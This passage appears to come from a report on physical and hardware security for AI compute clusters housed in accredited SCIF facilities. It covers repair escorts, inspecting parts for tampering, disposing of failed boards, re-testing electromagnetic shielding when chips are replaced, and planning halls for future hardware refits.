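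The simplest way to reduce escorting is to vet the regular repair crew as custodians. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also prefers maintenance workers who are already approved to access the protected information. A lab would still need escorts for outside specialists, but those visits should be less common. In a government SCIF, the security officer sets the ratio of escorts to visitors case by case, so one escort might watch several technicians working together.

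Waiting for access could cost far more than the escorts. Suppose each of the 10,000 repairs waits one extra day. If each failure disables a server with eight accelerators, the cluster loses 80,000 accelerator-days a year, or 0.2 percent of its capacity, worth about $4 million. If each failure disables a rack of 72, it loses 2 percent, worth about $34 million. Spare servers inside the hall would reduce both losses, since the cluster could use them while repairs wait.

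### Bringing parts in

Every replacement part gives an attacker another chance to get something inside the perimeter. Thiergart and colleagues call for inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also want labs to test a sample of new accelerators to check that the chips protect memory, reject unsigned code and can prove their identity and configuration cryptographically, which is called attestation.

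Testing a sample is a good way to find a fault that affects every chip, but it can easily miss a few that someone has tampered with. If one board in a batch of 1,000 contains a hidden transmitter, testing 100 boards at random has a 90 percent chance of missing it. With ten bad boards, the test would miss all of them about 35 percent of the time. This is a reason to give every critical board at least a basic physical inspection.

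About three full-time inspectors could check the parts used for repairs, since 10,000 parts a year at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. Replacing the whole cluster would be much harder. Inspecting 100,000 accelerators would take 50,000 hours, or about 125 inspectors working for three months. The owner could instead inspect the chips over a longer period, as the factory shipped them, and keep them in guarded storage until the hall was ready.

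Buying spares with the original chips would also help. The owner could inspect both together and store the spares inside the perimeter, so an attacker would have fewer chances to intercept an urgent replacement. The spares would lose value in storage, and they would share any design fault in the original chips. For common parts such as power supplies, using a second supplier would reduce the risk of a shared fault.

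Repair tools need similar control. The ICD 705 specification requires computerized diagnostic equipment to stay under control within a SCIF, and the owner must prevent classified data from leaving on it. A vendor's technician therefore couldn't plug in a laptop, copy the error logs and take the laptop to the next customer. The site would need its own diagnostic equipment and a way to review any log before sending it to the vendor.

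### Taking failed parts out

Failed parts may have to stay on site because they could still contain protected data. A drive keeps its contents without power, and a broken one may be impossible to erase reliably. An accelerator's main memory normally loses its contents when the power is off, but its board also has chips that keep firmware and settings without power. On some designs, these chips might also hold logs or cryptographic keys.

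The specification's rule for broken copiers and classified fax machines is a useful guide for replacing chips. The owner must erase any volatile memory, which needs power to hold data, then remove the other memory and disks for destruction. A separate intelligence directive, ICD 503, governs storage media entering or leaving a SCIF. The facility checklist includes a request for the manufacturer's statement of which memory is volatile in each multifunction office machine. A lab should get the same statement for every type of board before buying it, because without one it may have no safe basis for returning the boards.

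Losing the right to return boards could cost more than all the escorts. If 2,000 of the 10,000 repairs replaced a board worth $30,000, and the vendor gave no credit for boards it couldn't inspect, the owner would lose $60 million a year. The lab could negotiate a warranty that lets it keep failed parts, or ask the vendor to set up a repair workshop inside the secure area. The vendor might charge more for either, but it would have some reason to agree because it would want to know why its boards failed.

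The owner should keep a few suspicious failed parts for investigation instead of destroying them, because a board that fails after an unexplained firmware change could be evidence of tampering.

Destroying a whole generation of retired hardware could lose much more money. At Epoch's hardware cost of $26 billion per gigawatt, the 200-megawatt cluster's servers and network would cost $5.2 billion. If they could have sold for 10 percent of that after several years, destroying them would lose $520 million. Removing and destroying only the parts that store data could save much of this value, but the owner would need approval for that method and would have to take apart thousands of servers. The lab could also keep hardware it still finds useful inside the perimeter for less demanding work.

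### When new chips reopen the shield

Denser chips don't necessarily need new openings in the shield. The heat that has to leave a hall depends on its total power, so 100 megawatts of new racks produce the same heat as 100 megawatts of old ones. If the new racks can use the same supply voltage and water temperatures, most of the work may be inside the hall. Switching from air to water cooling would be a bigger change, because pipes would have to replace ducts through the shield.

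If the owner instead raises a shielded hall from 100 to 150 megawatts, its 480-volt supply would have to carry about 180,000 amps in each phase, up from 120,000, so the owner would need larger or additional power filters. Cooling water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would have to flow at 3.6 cubic meters per second, up from 2.4. The earlier design, which relied on narrow pipes to block radio waves, would need 4,500 pipes in each direction instead of 3,000.

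The owner could avoid the extra pipes by letting the water warm by 15 degrees instead of 10, since 2.4 cubic meters per second would then carry away all 150 megawatts. This would work only if the chips and chillers could handle the larger temperature difference, which is worth checking before anyone cuts the shield.

When a site installs a new type of chip, specialists should repeat the emissions test on a working rack and compare the results with the protection the hall already has. A new pipe or power line can weaken the shield even if the chips haven't changed, so testers should measure the shielding around the opening. Replacing a part with an identical one normally shouldn't require either test.

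The ICD 705 documents don't require a full new set of emission measurements for every chip model. The TEMPEST specialist reviews renovation plans as well as new designs, and the periodic evaluation covers TEMPEST. An approval could cover ordinary commercial equipment in general. For AI hardware, a sensible condition would be to measure each new rack design once and repeat the measurements if the manufacturer changes the rack's power supply, shielding or main circuit boards.

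Builders working inside an operating SCIF would have to stay behind barriers, and the accrediting official could order another search for listening devices after a significant renovation. The owner could make the work easier by clearing one hall of protected information and disconnecting it from the network, but would have to search the hall before using it again.

A site that temporarily gives up its accreditation may still have to meet the newer rules. A former SCIF that has stayed under Secret-level control for less than a year can be eligible for reaccreditation under its earlier standard. But if the owner made major modifications during that time, ODNI's rule would still require the current standard.

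### Making replacement easier

Installing spare openings is probably the cheapest way to prepare for replacing the chips. The specification allows owners to install extra conduit for future utilities if they fill it with soundproofing material and cap it. In a shielded wall, each spare opening would also need something to block radio waves, perhaps a tested metal cover. Adding 1,500 spare pipes in each direction for the 150-megawatt hall would cost $3 million to $30 million, using the earlier assumption of $1,000 to $10,000 per pipe. A building with idle chips costs about $67 million a month, so even at $30 million the pipes would pay for themselves if they shortened the outage by two weeks.

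The mantraps also need to accommodate future racks, which may be taller or heavier than the current ones. If a new rack doesn't fit, workers may have to dismantle it outside or enlarge the entrance. A delivery entrance with two large interlocking doors would be better than holding a perimeter door open, which ICD 705 allows only while an approved person watches it continuously.

Preapproved rack types would reduce the review needed for each expansion. The officials responsible for the building, its emissions and its computers could examine one complete rack, then allow the lab to install more of the same type up to a fixed power limit. The manufacturer would have to report changes to parts and firmware, because two racks with the same model number can differ inside. The sample tests in the SL5 draft could help catch unreported changes.

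An official could approve a range of configurations, with limits on total power, network connections, firmware and measured emissions. This would suit a lab that often rearranges its cluster. The official would have to examine the least secure combination the limits allowed, which might be hard to identify. Approval for unknown future chips would be much less convincing, since nobody could measure their emissions yet.

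Continuous authorization would replace some of the large, occasional reviews of the computers with regular checks. If every accelerator supported attestation, software could compare the whole cluster with the approved inventory each day and report any unfamiliar chip or firmware. Routine replacements could then be approved much faster. These checks wouldn't detect a hole in the wall or a transmitter attached to a board, so the site would still need physical inspections. An independent reviewer would also have to check the monitoring software, especially at a lab that accredits itself.

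Such a lab should define what counts as a major modification before it buys its first chips. Otherwise, the chief security officer may have to decide while $5 billion of new hardware waits to be installed. A reasonable rule would require a new inspection, ideally by someone outside the company, for any new opening in the shield, increase in approved power, or worse result on an emissions test.

The owner can also schedule a chip replacement for the five-yearly evaluation, when inspectors will be visiting anyway and an empty hall is easier to search. A lab with more than one hall could refit them in turn. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's planned facility, which it designed with replacement in mind, will have two data halls above a separate mechanical level, so it might be refitted this way. A lab that needs every hall for one training run would still have to stop or shrink the run during each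 refit, unless it had a spare hall and enough power to start the new chips before shutting down the old ones.
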